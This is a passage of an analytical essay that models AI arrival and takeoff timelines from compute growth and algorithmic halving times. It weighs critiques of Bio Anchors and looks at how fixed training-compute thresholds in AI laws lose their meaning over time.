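2. Plausible estimates of that amount span many orders of magnitude, and 20 years of growth would cover a fair share of them.
3. Effective compute keeps growing.
4. Once developers can afford enough compute, they build the system, and other people put it to use soon enough to change the world before the deadline.

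Forecasting when enough compute will be available doesn't require the fourth premise, but the claim about transformative AI does, because transformative AI is defined by its effects.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a finite requirement exists. If it does, the forecaster expects the effective-compute gap to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 OOM and a standard deviation of 3 OOM, which gives about a two-in-three chance that the gap is between 3 and 9 OOM. Physical compute grows fourfold a year (0.602 OOM) for four years, then about 1.6-fold a year (0.2 OOM).

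If effective compute rises by R orders of magnitude before the deadline, the probability of arrival is

P = 0.8 × Φ((R − 6) / 3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. With a halving time of 8 months, for example, algorithms add 0.45 OOM a year, so R after four years is 4 × (0.602 + 0.45), or 4.2. That is 0.6 standard deviations below the average gap. About 28% of the distribution lies below that point, and 80% of 28% is 22%.

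| Halving time | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 months | 33% | 76% | 80% |
| 8 months | 22% | 61% | 80% |
| 14 months | 16% | 42% | 76% |
| 22 months | 13% | 32% | 67% |

(About 2% of the distribution lies below zero, which would mean that today's compute is already enough. Removing that part lowers the figures by less than two percentage points.)

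With a 20-year deadline, the one-in-three claim is true in every row. With a ten-year deadline, it narrowly fails at a halving time of 22 months. With a four-year deadline, it is true only at 2 months, since the exact probability at 5 months is 32.6%, just under one in three.

The probabilities for the fastest and slowest halving times differ much less over 20 years than over four, even though the gains differ by 33 OOM over 20 years and only 6.6 over four. Over 20 years, even the slowest halving time produces a gain of 8.9 OOM, which is larger than most of the plausible gaps, so any further gain closes only the few largest ones. Over four years, the gains run from 3.1 to 9.6 OOM, where most of the plausible gaps lie, so each additional OOM raises the probability a lot.

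No halving time raises the probability above 80%, because faster growth doesn't help if no amount of compute would be enough. Over long periods, the forecaster's confidence that some amount would be enough therefore matters more than whether the halving time is 8 months or 2.

### If growth slows or stops

Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's Bio Anchors report amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) would continue indefinitely. If it did, there would eventually be enough compute even for something as wasteful as simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Alexander, who recounts the objection in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

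The second part of that reply assumes that AGI will arrive soon, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Growth in compute could also slow for reasons unrelated to transistors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, calculate that spending on the largest training runs grew by about 370% a year between 2012 and 2022, far faster than chips became cheaper. A developer can easily multiply a small budget, but going from $1 billion to $100 billion requires new data centres, power plants and chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a model by 2030.

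The example already includes a slowdown after four years. The next table gives the 20-year probability for each of three worse cases.

| Halving time | Algorithms slow in step with compute | Compute stops growing after four years | Algorithms can gain only 2 OOM more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 5 months | 79% | 80% | 56% |
| 8 months | 72% | 77% | 56% |
| 14 months | 60% | 56% | 56% |
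| 22 months | 52% | 37% | 56% |

In the first case, the growth of compute slows to a third of its old pace after year four, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The claim still holds in every row, but a halving time of 22 months now gives a probability only slightly above 50%.

The second case comes closest to testing nostalgebraist's objection. If physical compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the claim holds by only a few percentage points at a halving time of 22 months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow, though, and the defensible range of halving times at fixed compute extends to 32 months. If the halving time is 14 months until compute stops growing and 32 months afterwards, the probability is 32%, just under one in three. The claim therefore depends on some continued growth in compute only if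 algorithms improve slowly.

If total algorithmic gains are capped at 2 orders of magnitude, the probability over 20 years is 56% at all five reference halving times, because all of them reach the cap in time, the slowest after about 12 years. Even with no further algorithmic progress, growth in physical compute would give 36%. Over four years, the same cap reduces the probability more for fast halving times, from 71% to 24% at 2 months.

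### How large the requirement could be

The average gap of 6 OOM is the forecaster's most debatable choice. The next table shows how large that average could be before the 20-year probability falls below one in three, if the standard deviation stays at 3 and the chance of a finite requirement at 80%.

| Halving time | Largest average gap, algorithms at a steady pace | Largest average gap, algorithms slowing with compute |
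|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 42.4 OOM | 23.1 OOM |
| 5 months | 20.7 OOM | 13.0 OOM |
| 8 months | 15.3 OOM | 10.4 OOM |
| 14 months | 11.4 OOM | 8.6 OOM |
| 22 months | 9.5 OOM | 7.8 OOM |

With a halving time of 8 months, the average requirement could be tens of thousands of times larger than in the example, even with the slowdown. With a halving time of 22 months and the slowdown, it could be only about 60 times larger. A forecaster who believes algorithmic progress is slow therefore needs a good argument for the size of the gap.

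The claim still holds, though by a smaller margin than before, with the Bio Anchors gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 2020. If physical compute has since grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms have had a halving time of 22 months, 7 orders of magnitude remain at the start of 2027. With an average gap of 7, the probability of closing it within 20 years is 59% if the halving time stays at 22 months, or 42% if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

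In her most pessimistic estimate, Cotra allowed for the possibility that developers would need about 10^45 operations, which she calculated was the total performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematodes (tiny worms). Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23. A forecaster who centred the whole distribution on the evolutionary figure would have started with a gap of 22 OOM. With a halving time of 8 months, 15 OOM would remain in 2027, and the claim would barely hold if algorithms kept improving at that pace but fail if they slowed. With a halving time of 22 months, 17 OOM would remain and the claim would fail either way.

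Few people would be certain of that figure. Alexander notes that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible estimate, which is based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the model's results. Experience has also ruled out one of the low estimates, which assumed that AGI would need to plan only seconds ahead. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they aren't AGI. Alexander thinks the estimates that require planning over years are unlikely too, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks.

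The claim can also hold if the chance that a finite requirement exists is lower than 80%. With the original gap and a halving time of 22 months, it holds as long as that chance is at least 40%, or about 51% if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. If the chance is below one in three, the claim is false at every halving time.

### Whether compute estimates mean anything

A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate the computing power AGI requires. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the arrival date depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast knowledge about building minds grows, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. He writes that forecasters can extrapolate the first from existing graphs but know almost nothing about the third, and that ignorance of any one of the three is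 enough to ruin the prediction.

His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that this would lead to human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky compares counting operations to counting watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and nobody would expect AGI to appear once computers could draw that much power. An AGI will use computation differently from a brain, just as it will use energy differently, so he thinks neither number helps predict when it will arrive.

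Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had asked Cotra for her report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had begun to match insects when it used about as much power as an insect brain. He thinks computation is a better measure than power because extra power would mainly be useful for computation.

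Karnofsky argues more broadly that the compute estimates are a soft upper bound, as he had in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had raised. Bio Anchors describes one expensive route to transformative AI. By the time a developer can afford that route, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. If a new kind of AI provides a cheaper route, the forecast would be too late, but that would not make the long-run claim false.

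The bound holds only if the compute-intensive route would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra's calculation required, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level. This supports Karnofsky's view but not conclusively, because developers also changed their training methods, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about the original design.

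Yudkowsky also tested a steady halving time against the past. Cotra's rate of one halving every two to three years implied that someone could have matched AlphaGo with the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times the compute, which he found absurd. With a halving time of 8 months, the 2006 methods would have needed about 33,000 times the compute, which is less absurd. But his deeper objection remains, because researchers in 2006 could not get deep neural networks to work at all, and more compute would not have helped. The first premise assumes a finite requirement, which may not have existed for some past methods.

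In the example, a forecaster who accepts that the requirement is largely unknown should widen the distribution. Doubling the standard deviation to 6 OOM, and removing the part below zero, gives a 73% probability that AI arrives within 20 years if the halving time is 8 months, and 50% if it is 22 months. Greater uncertainty about the requirement makes it harder to defend a particular arrival date, but also harder to be confident that AI will take longer than 20 years.

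Yudkowsky also thinks AGI will eventually arrive. He considers this one of the rare predictable facts about the future, because human brains show that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress on it. He expected that if deep learning could not produce AGI before 2050, researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander points out that this gives AGI two ways to arrive early, and a forecast based on compute covers only one.

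Yudkowsky's other criticism applies directly to claims about "decades". He cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always place powerful AI thirty years in the future. Karnofsky answers that "a few decades" has been a good range to predict for the last few decades. He bases this on his own expectation that transformative AI will arrive around 2060, so it will not persuade someone who expects it much later. Past predictions are a reason for caution about how far away AI is, but one failed forecast is weak evidence against a claim that the probability is one in three.

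Data could also be a bottleneck that more compute would not remove. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one reader argued that language models were a lucky case, because people had already written the text they learn from, and that nobody knows what data an AGI would need. Another replied that developers can buy data. For a tenth of the price of a $10 billion training run, a company could employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to create training material. The second reader also noted that Cotra had given a 10% chance that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020, and suggested that anyone more worried about data should raise that figure. The example uses 20%.

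### Ten steps that all have to succeed

Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, reached a far lower probability by listing ten steps that must all succeed. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They estimated the chance that each step would succeed by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had, and made a second set of estimates for 2100.

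| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not delay it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
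| War does not delay it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not delay it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not delay it | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. They say the method could mislead if a forecaster left out alternative routes to the goal, or failed to raise the later probabilities after assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. They mention the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six coin flips in a row. They believe they avoided both errors, and they offer the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method can give high probabilities.

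Their milestone explains part of the difference from the example, because it requires AI to do nearly all physical work. AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did without that ability, and they recommend that anyone who thinks robots are unnecessary set the robot step to 100%. Doing so raises the total probability only to 0.7%. The running-cost step matters more, because they estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. AI would therefore be cheap enough only if its software were much more efficient than the brain's. Halving times measure how quickly the compute needed for training falls, so even a short one does not guarantee low running costs.

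The five possible delays are a more serious problem for the one-in-three claim. If every technical step were certain to succeed, the delays would still reduce the probability to 38%. If the invention of algorithms were instead given the paper's 60% chance, with the other steps still certain, the probability would fall to 23% and the claim would be false at every halving time.

However, the chance of a delay depends on how long the work takes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AI came within twenty years, it would probably come near the end of that period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the chance of derailment. A short halving time would therefore raise several of their probabilities together, because the technology would be ready sooner and a war or depression would have less time to interrupt it. If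 the halving time were long, most of their objection would still hold.

They also thought that early AI was unlikely to speed up its own development much, since steam engines, electricity and computer chips all helped to produce more of themselves without causing sudden growth. They argued that research was limited by money rather than human brainpower. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is evidence against their view of software progress. It is much weaker evidence about robots, chip factories or regulation.

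### From ability to effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of the argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology. But they think how fast it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's abilities improve. For instance, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

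Electricity shows how long such a change can take. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recount, factory owners first used electric motors simply to replace steam engines, and gained much more once they redesigned their factories around the new technology. The price of electricity and the amount in use both changed gradually over decades.

If people need ten years to put a sufficiently capable AI to use, it has to exist within ten years for its effects to arrive within twenty. The ten-year column of the first table puts the probability of that at 61% for a halving time of 8 months and 32% for 22 months. If algorithmic progress also slows in step with compute, the probability is 43% at 8 months, 31% at 14 and 26% at 22, so the claim fails at 14 and 22 months. Even in the slowest of these cases, the claim holds for delays of up to just under seven years.

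Delay therefore makes the halving time important again, because it brings a distant deadline closer. The delay could shrink if AI helped organisations to adapt, or grow if governments restricted its use. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to adapt faster, for example by making drug testing more efficient.

They also doubt that AI's abilities are advancing as evenly as many forecasts suggest. They think AI is improving faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If transformative AI depends on the open-ended tasks, the effective-compute gap is larger than progress on the checkable ones suggests. According to the second table of break-even values, it could be larger by several OOM at a halving time of 8 months, but by fewer than 2 at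 22 months if algorithms slow with compute.

### The probabilities in Bio Anchors

Cotra's Bio Anchors report shows how an error in the halving time affects a real forecast's probabilities for near and distant deadlines. According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise by 6.1 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2031, and by 17.8 between 2020 and 2052. On this reading, the forecast placed about a tenth of the plausible requirements within 6.1 orders of magnitude of the 2020 level, and about half within 17.8. At the observed growth of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would rise by 11.3 orders of magnitude by 2031. Linear interpolation between the two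 points then gives about a 28% chance of arrival by that year, almost three times the original 10% or so. If the expected growth was 2.5-fold a year, which better fits a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and a median of about 2050, the same calculation gives about 43%.

Faster growth could raise Cotra's probability for 2100 from "almost 80%" to 90% at most, because she gave a 10% chance that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020's ideas. Correcting the growth rates, including a halving time that was far too long, therefore overturns her low probability of early arrival but not her high long-run probability.

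In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra said she expected the model to overestimate the probability in the very short term, such as 2025, because developers would still need data, testing and regulatory approval even if they could afford the compute. She expected it to underestimate the probability for dates as distant as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. The recalculated figures for 2031 are therefore probably too high, while a new path could lift the probability for 2100 above 90%.

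## How long takeoff lasts

If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, AI takes years rather than decades to go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, at all five reference halving times. If compute stopped growing, researchers without help from AI would need 2 to 24 years to make the same progress. Takeoff could last less than a year, but that depends on how much AI speeds up research as well as on the halving time.

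### Where takeoff starts and ends

Forecasters measure takeoff between different milestones, so two forecasts can give different durations without disagreeing. Davidson's main measure starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%. These percentages weight each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

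The 20% is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought that a single success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. AI able to automate 20% could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

His full analysis, the *Takeoff speeds report*, also considers measures of AI's effects. One is the time it takes for the world economy's growth rate to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Another comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson trusts his forecasts of AI's abilities more, because regulation or a shortage of equipment could delay the economic effects by an unknown amount.

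*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario, treats takeoff as the period from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

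| Start | End | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | 3 years (Davidson) |
| AI matches professionals at all cognitive tasks | AI far surpasses them | Under 1 year (Davidson) |
| Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year (Kokotajlo and Lifland) |

### A gap of four orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to perform 20% of them. That is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, though he would not be surprised by a gap of 1 or 8.

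| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of task need much more compute than others | About 5 OOM | 4 |
| Gains from more compute on one kind of task | About 5 OOM | 3 |
| Some tasks give feedback only after months | More than 5 OOM | 2 |
| Brain size and ability in different animals | About 3 OOM | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOM | 3 |
| Companies find it hard to automate only part of a job | Smaller (no figure) | 4 |

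To estimate the gains from more compute, Davidson compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, which used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. He guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them.

The estimate from human brains is more speculative. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10% increases, or roughly 110 points, which Davidson thought enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times the compute, or 2 OOM. But the comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. For example, a calculator easily multiplies seven-digit numbers, which a person with a very low IQ cannot do mentally.

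The last row of the table is an argument for a smaller gap. If companies can't easily hand part of a job to AI, they will automate little until it can do nearly all of the job, so the 20% milestone will come shortly before the 100% milestone.

The gap also depends on how much compute the endpoint requires. Davidson's estimate of the gap falls to 2 or 3 OOM if 10^30 FLOP would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and rises to 5 or 6 OOM if the requirement is 10^38 FLOP or more. A forecaster who expects AI to reach the endpoint with relatively little compute should therefore expect a shorter takeoff.

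### Durations without help from AI

The forecasting formula also gives the length of takeoff if G is measured from the start of takeoff to its end, instead of from today's systems. With physical compute growing fourfold a year, c is 0.602.

| Halving time | 4 OOM, compute growing | 8 OOM, compute growing | 4 OOM, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 5.5 years |
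| 8 months | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 8.9 years |
| 14 months | 4.7 years | 9.3 years | 15.5 years |
| 22 months | 5.2 years | 10.4 years | 24 years |

Even at the top of Davidson's range for the gap, takeoff lasts little more than ten years if compute keeps growing. Growth in compute alone would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in 6.6 years.

This limit disappears when compute is fixed, because algorithms then have to supply all the progress. Takeoff lasts eleven times as long with a halving time of 22 months as with one of 2 months, instead of about three times as long.

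The fixed-compute figures may also be too short, because researchers measured halving times while compute was growing, and some improvements save more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. But at 10^25 FLOP, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. With that correction, closing four orders of magnitude at fixed compute would take 10 years instead of 7.6. Davidson thinks the real error is probably small, because companies are likely to compare models released only months apart.

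The conclusion that takeoff lasts years rather than decades depends more on how fast compute grows than on this correction. Davidson's first estimate, which left out help from AI, was 8 years. He assumed that software efficiency would at first double only every 2.5 years, and that training runs would grow more slowly once the largest run used as much of the world's AI chip supply as it could. If compute grows only 1.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the 4 OOM durations triple, to 5 years at a halving time of 2 months, 11 years at 8 months and 16 years at 22 months.

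### Durations with help from AI

During takeoff, AI would do a growing share of AI research. If it makes algorithmic progress m times as fast as humans alone would, the duration becomes

duration = G / (c + m × a)

Here a has to be the rate without AI's help. Some halving times from late 2026 already include that help, so applying m to them would count it twice.

The next table uses a gap of 4 OOM. The second column assumes a tenfold speed-up from the first day. In the third, the speed-up grows from 1 to 10 as AI crosses the gap, rising by the same percentage over each equal part of it. The last column gives the constant speed-up at which takeoff would last one year.

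| Halving time without AI | m = 10 throughout | m rises from 1 to 10 | m needed for a one-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.9 |
| 5 months | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 4.7 |
| 8 months | 0.8 years | 2.1 years | 7.5 |
| 14 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 years | 13 |
| 22 months | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 21 |

A constant tenfold speed-up makes takeoff shorter than a year at halving times of 2, 5 and 8 months, but not at 14 or 22. It also makes the duration more sensitive to the halving time. Takeoff lasts about eight times as long at 22 months as at 2 with the speed-up, but only three times as long when AI doesn't help.

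A gradual speed-up is more realistic because AI starts by automating only some research tasks. Davidson calculates that automating half of them would at least double the rate of research, since people could concentrate on the other half. Even unlimited AI labour could raise the rate only about eightfold, because some tasks would still need people. In his model, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast on average. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 5 years.

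When Davidson varied the inputs over 10,000 simulations, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal estimate had the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for delays missing from the model.

### The *AI 2027* method

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast takeoff without using effective compute. They estimated how many years human researchers with a fixed supply of compute would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed up that work. They place two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research.

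| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5, 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250, 2,000 | 0.16 years |

(The four years exclude a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.)

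The speed-up rises during each step. If it grows by the same percentage for each equal share of the work, a step that would take humans N years takes

N × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

years, where m₁ and m₂ are the speed-ups at its start and end. For the middle step, that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.3 years, which matches the published result.

This method has no explicit halving time, but the human-only years depend on how fast algorithms improve without AI. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland judged how long a scientific obstacle might last by looking at a decade of progress in game-playing AI, during which compute also grew. If compute grew fourfold a year, one year of that progress would take longer with compute held fixed: 2.3 years if the halving time is 8 months, or 4.7 years if it is 22 months.

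A slower baseline also lengthens later steps more than proportionally. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years' worth of research would precede AI that can replace the company's median researcher, and that humans would need five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. That step would multiply accumulated research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so it would multiply the total by 1.5², to almost 34 years, which requires about 19 more years of research. If humans needed ten years for the first step instead of five, the factors would be 2 and 4, and the next step would require 60 years of research. With the same speed-ups, its calendar time would rise from under four months to about eleven.

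The speed-ups matter even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. In one, they started from informal polls and guessed that researchers with a thirtieth of their usual compute would work 22% as fast. Making everyone 30 times faster without adding compute would then speed up progress about sevenfold (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 for having more copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halved it because identical copies would share blind spots. This gave a 26-fold speed-up. The second method gave 24, and the third gave 417, which they considered too high.

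If a shortage of compute for experiments kept research at five times the human-only pace throughout, the work that would take humans alone 118 years would take almost 24 calendar years instead of about one. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence, which assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

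According to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. That supports the early part of the forecast but does not test speed-ups of 25 or more.

### Extrapolating from Anthropic's progress

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It would compound if more capable AI sped up researchers further, helping them produce still more capable AI.

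An invented example shows how compounding shortens takeoff. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its speed doubles again each time it covers what used to take a year. The first year's worth of progress takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. Any number of these steps would fit within a year. Closing a gap of 4 OOM would take about 8 months if the halving time was 2 months before the speedup, and just under 12 months if it was 22.

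If progress stayed at twice the old pace, the same gap would take between 10 months and 2.6 years, and takeoff would be shorter than a year only at a halving time of 2 months. If progress compounded more slowly, with each doubling of speed requiring two years' worth of progress, the upper limit on the length of takeoff would be two years. A prediction of superintelligence within a year therefore depends mainly on how much progress it takes to double the speed of research, and on whether the doubling continues.

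Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion from METR's report on 12 November. He saw strong evidence that AI would soon automate all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. The report had persuaded him that modest gains in AI's abilities add more research labour than he had thought, but a lack of compute could still limit what that labour achieves. In a revised version six days later, he emphasised the evidence for continued acceleration more, but still thought either outcome was possible.

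In his first version, Davidson expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without continued acceleration. If that speedup is relative to the historical pace and applies throughout takeoff, closing a gap of 4 OOM would take 7 to 10 months at a halving time of 2 months, 1.3 to 1.9 years at 8 months, and 1.7 to 2.6 years at 22 months.

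## How long a fixed compute threshold keeps its meaning

A fixed compute threshold does not cover the same abilities for long. An ability that now takes ten times the threshold's compute will need less than the threshold in seven months to six years, depending on the halving time. The laws in force are also meant to do two things that conflict. They are meant to cover dangerous abilities, which requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and to single out the most advanced models, which requires raising it as training runs grow.

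### The thresholds in force

Laws use training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties.

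The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

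South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A model must also meet other criteria, such as using state-of-the-art technology, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains.

| Law | Threshold | Can it cover a model below the threshold? | Who can change the number |
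|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Yes, if the European Commission designates it | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | No | Legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | No | Government, by decree |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Above 10^26 | No | Legislature |

The Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the threshold directly from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it.

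Laws also differ in what compute they count. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention models distilled from larger ones. Under EU guidelines from July 2025, a developer who distils a large model must count the compute used to create the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). This makes it harder to stay below the threshold through distillation, but a developer who reaches the same ability independently with better algorithms can still stay below it.

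### Covering an ability or following the frontier

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help cause such harm is just as dangerous after other developers have built more capable ones. To keep covering models with that ability, the threshold would have to fall as the compute needed to train them falls.

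Yet the yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model in step with the most advanced AI development. The Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes updates as a way to keep identifying the most advanced models.

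The next table shows how much a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, set at the end of 2026, would have to change to meet each of these aims. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold that follows them has to rise 125-fold in three years, whatever the halving time.

| Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | Threshold for the same ability, end of 2029 | Threshold that follows the largest runs, end of 2029 |
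|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.55 years | 4 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 22 months | 6.1 years | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

Even at a halving time of 22 months, the two thresholds end up differing by a factor of almost 400. Leaving the threshold at 10^26 would meet neither aim, because it would miss some models as capable as those it covers today and apply to many developers far behind the frontier.

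For a law about dangerous abilities, the relevant halving time is that of catch-up progress, because the regulator needs to know how soon other developers can match an existing model with less compute than the threshold. The defensible range is 2 to 12 months, so the compute needed would fall tenfold in about seven months to 3.3 years. Scher's forecast for MIRI, a 20-fold fall in one year, implies a tenfold fall in about nine months, with an 80% interval of five months to 3.3 years. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would therefore probably require less compute than even the EU's threshold before 2031.

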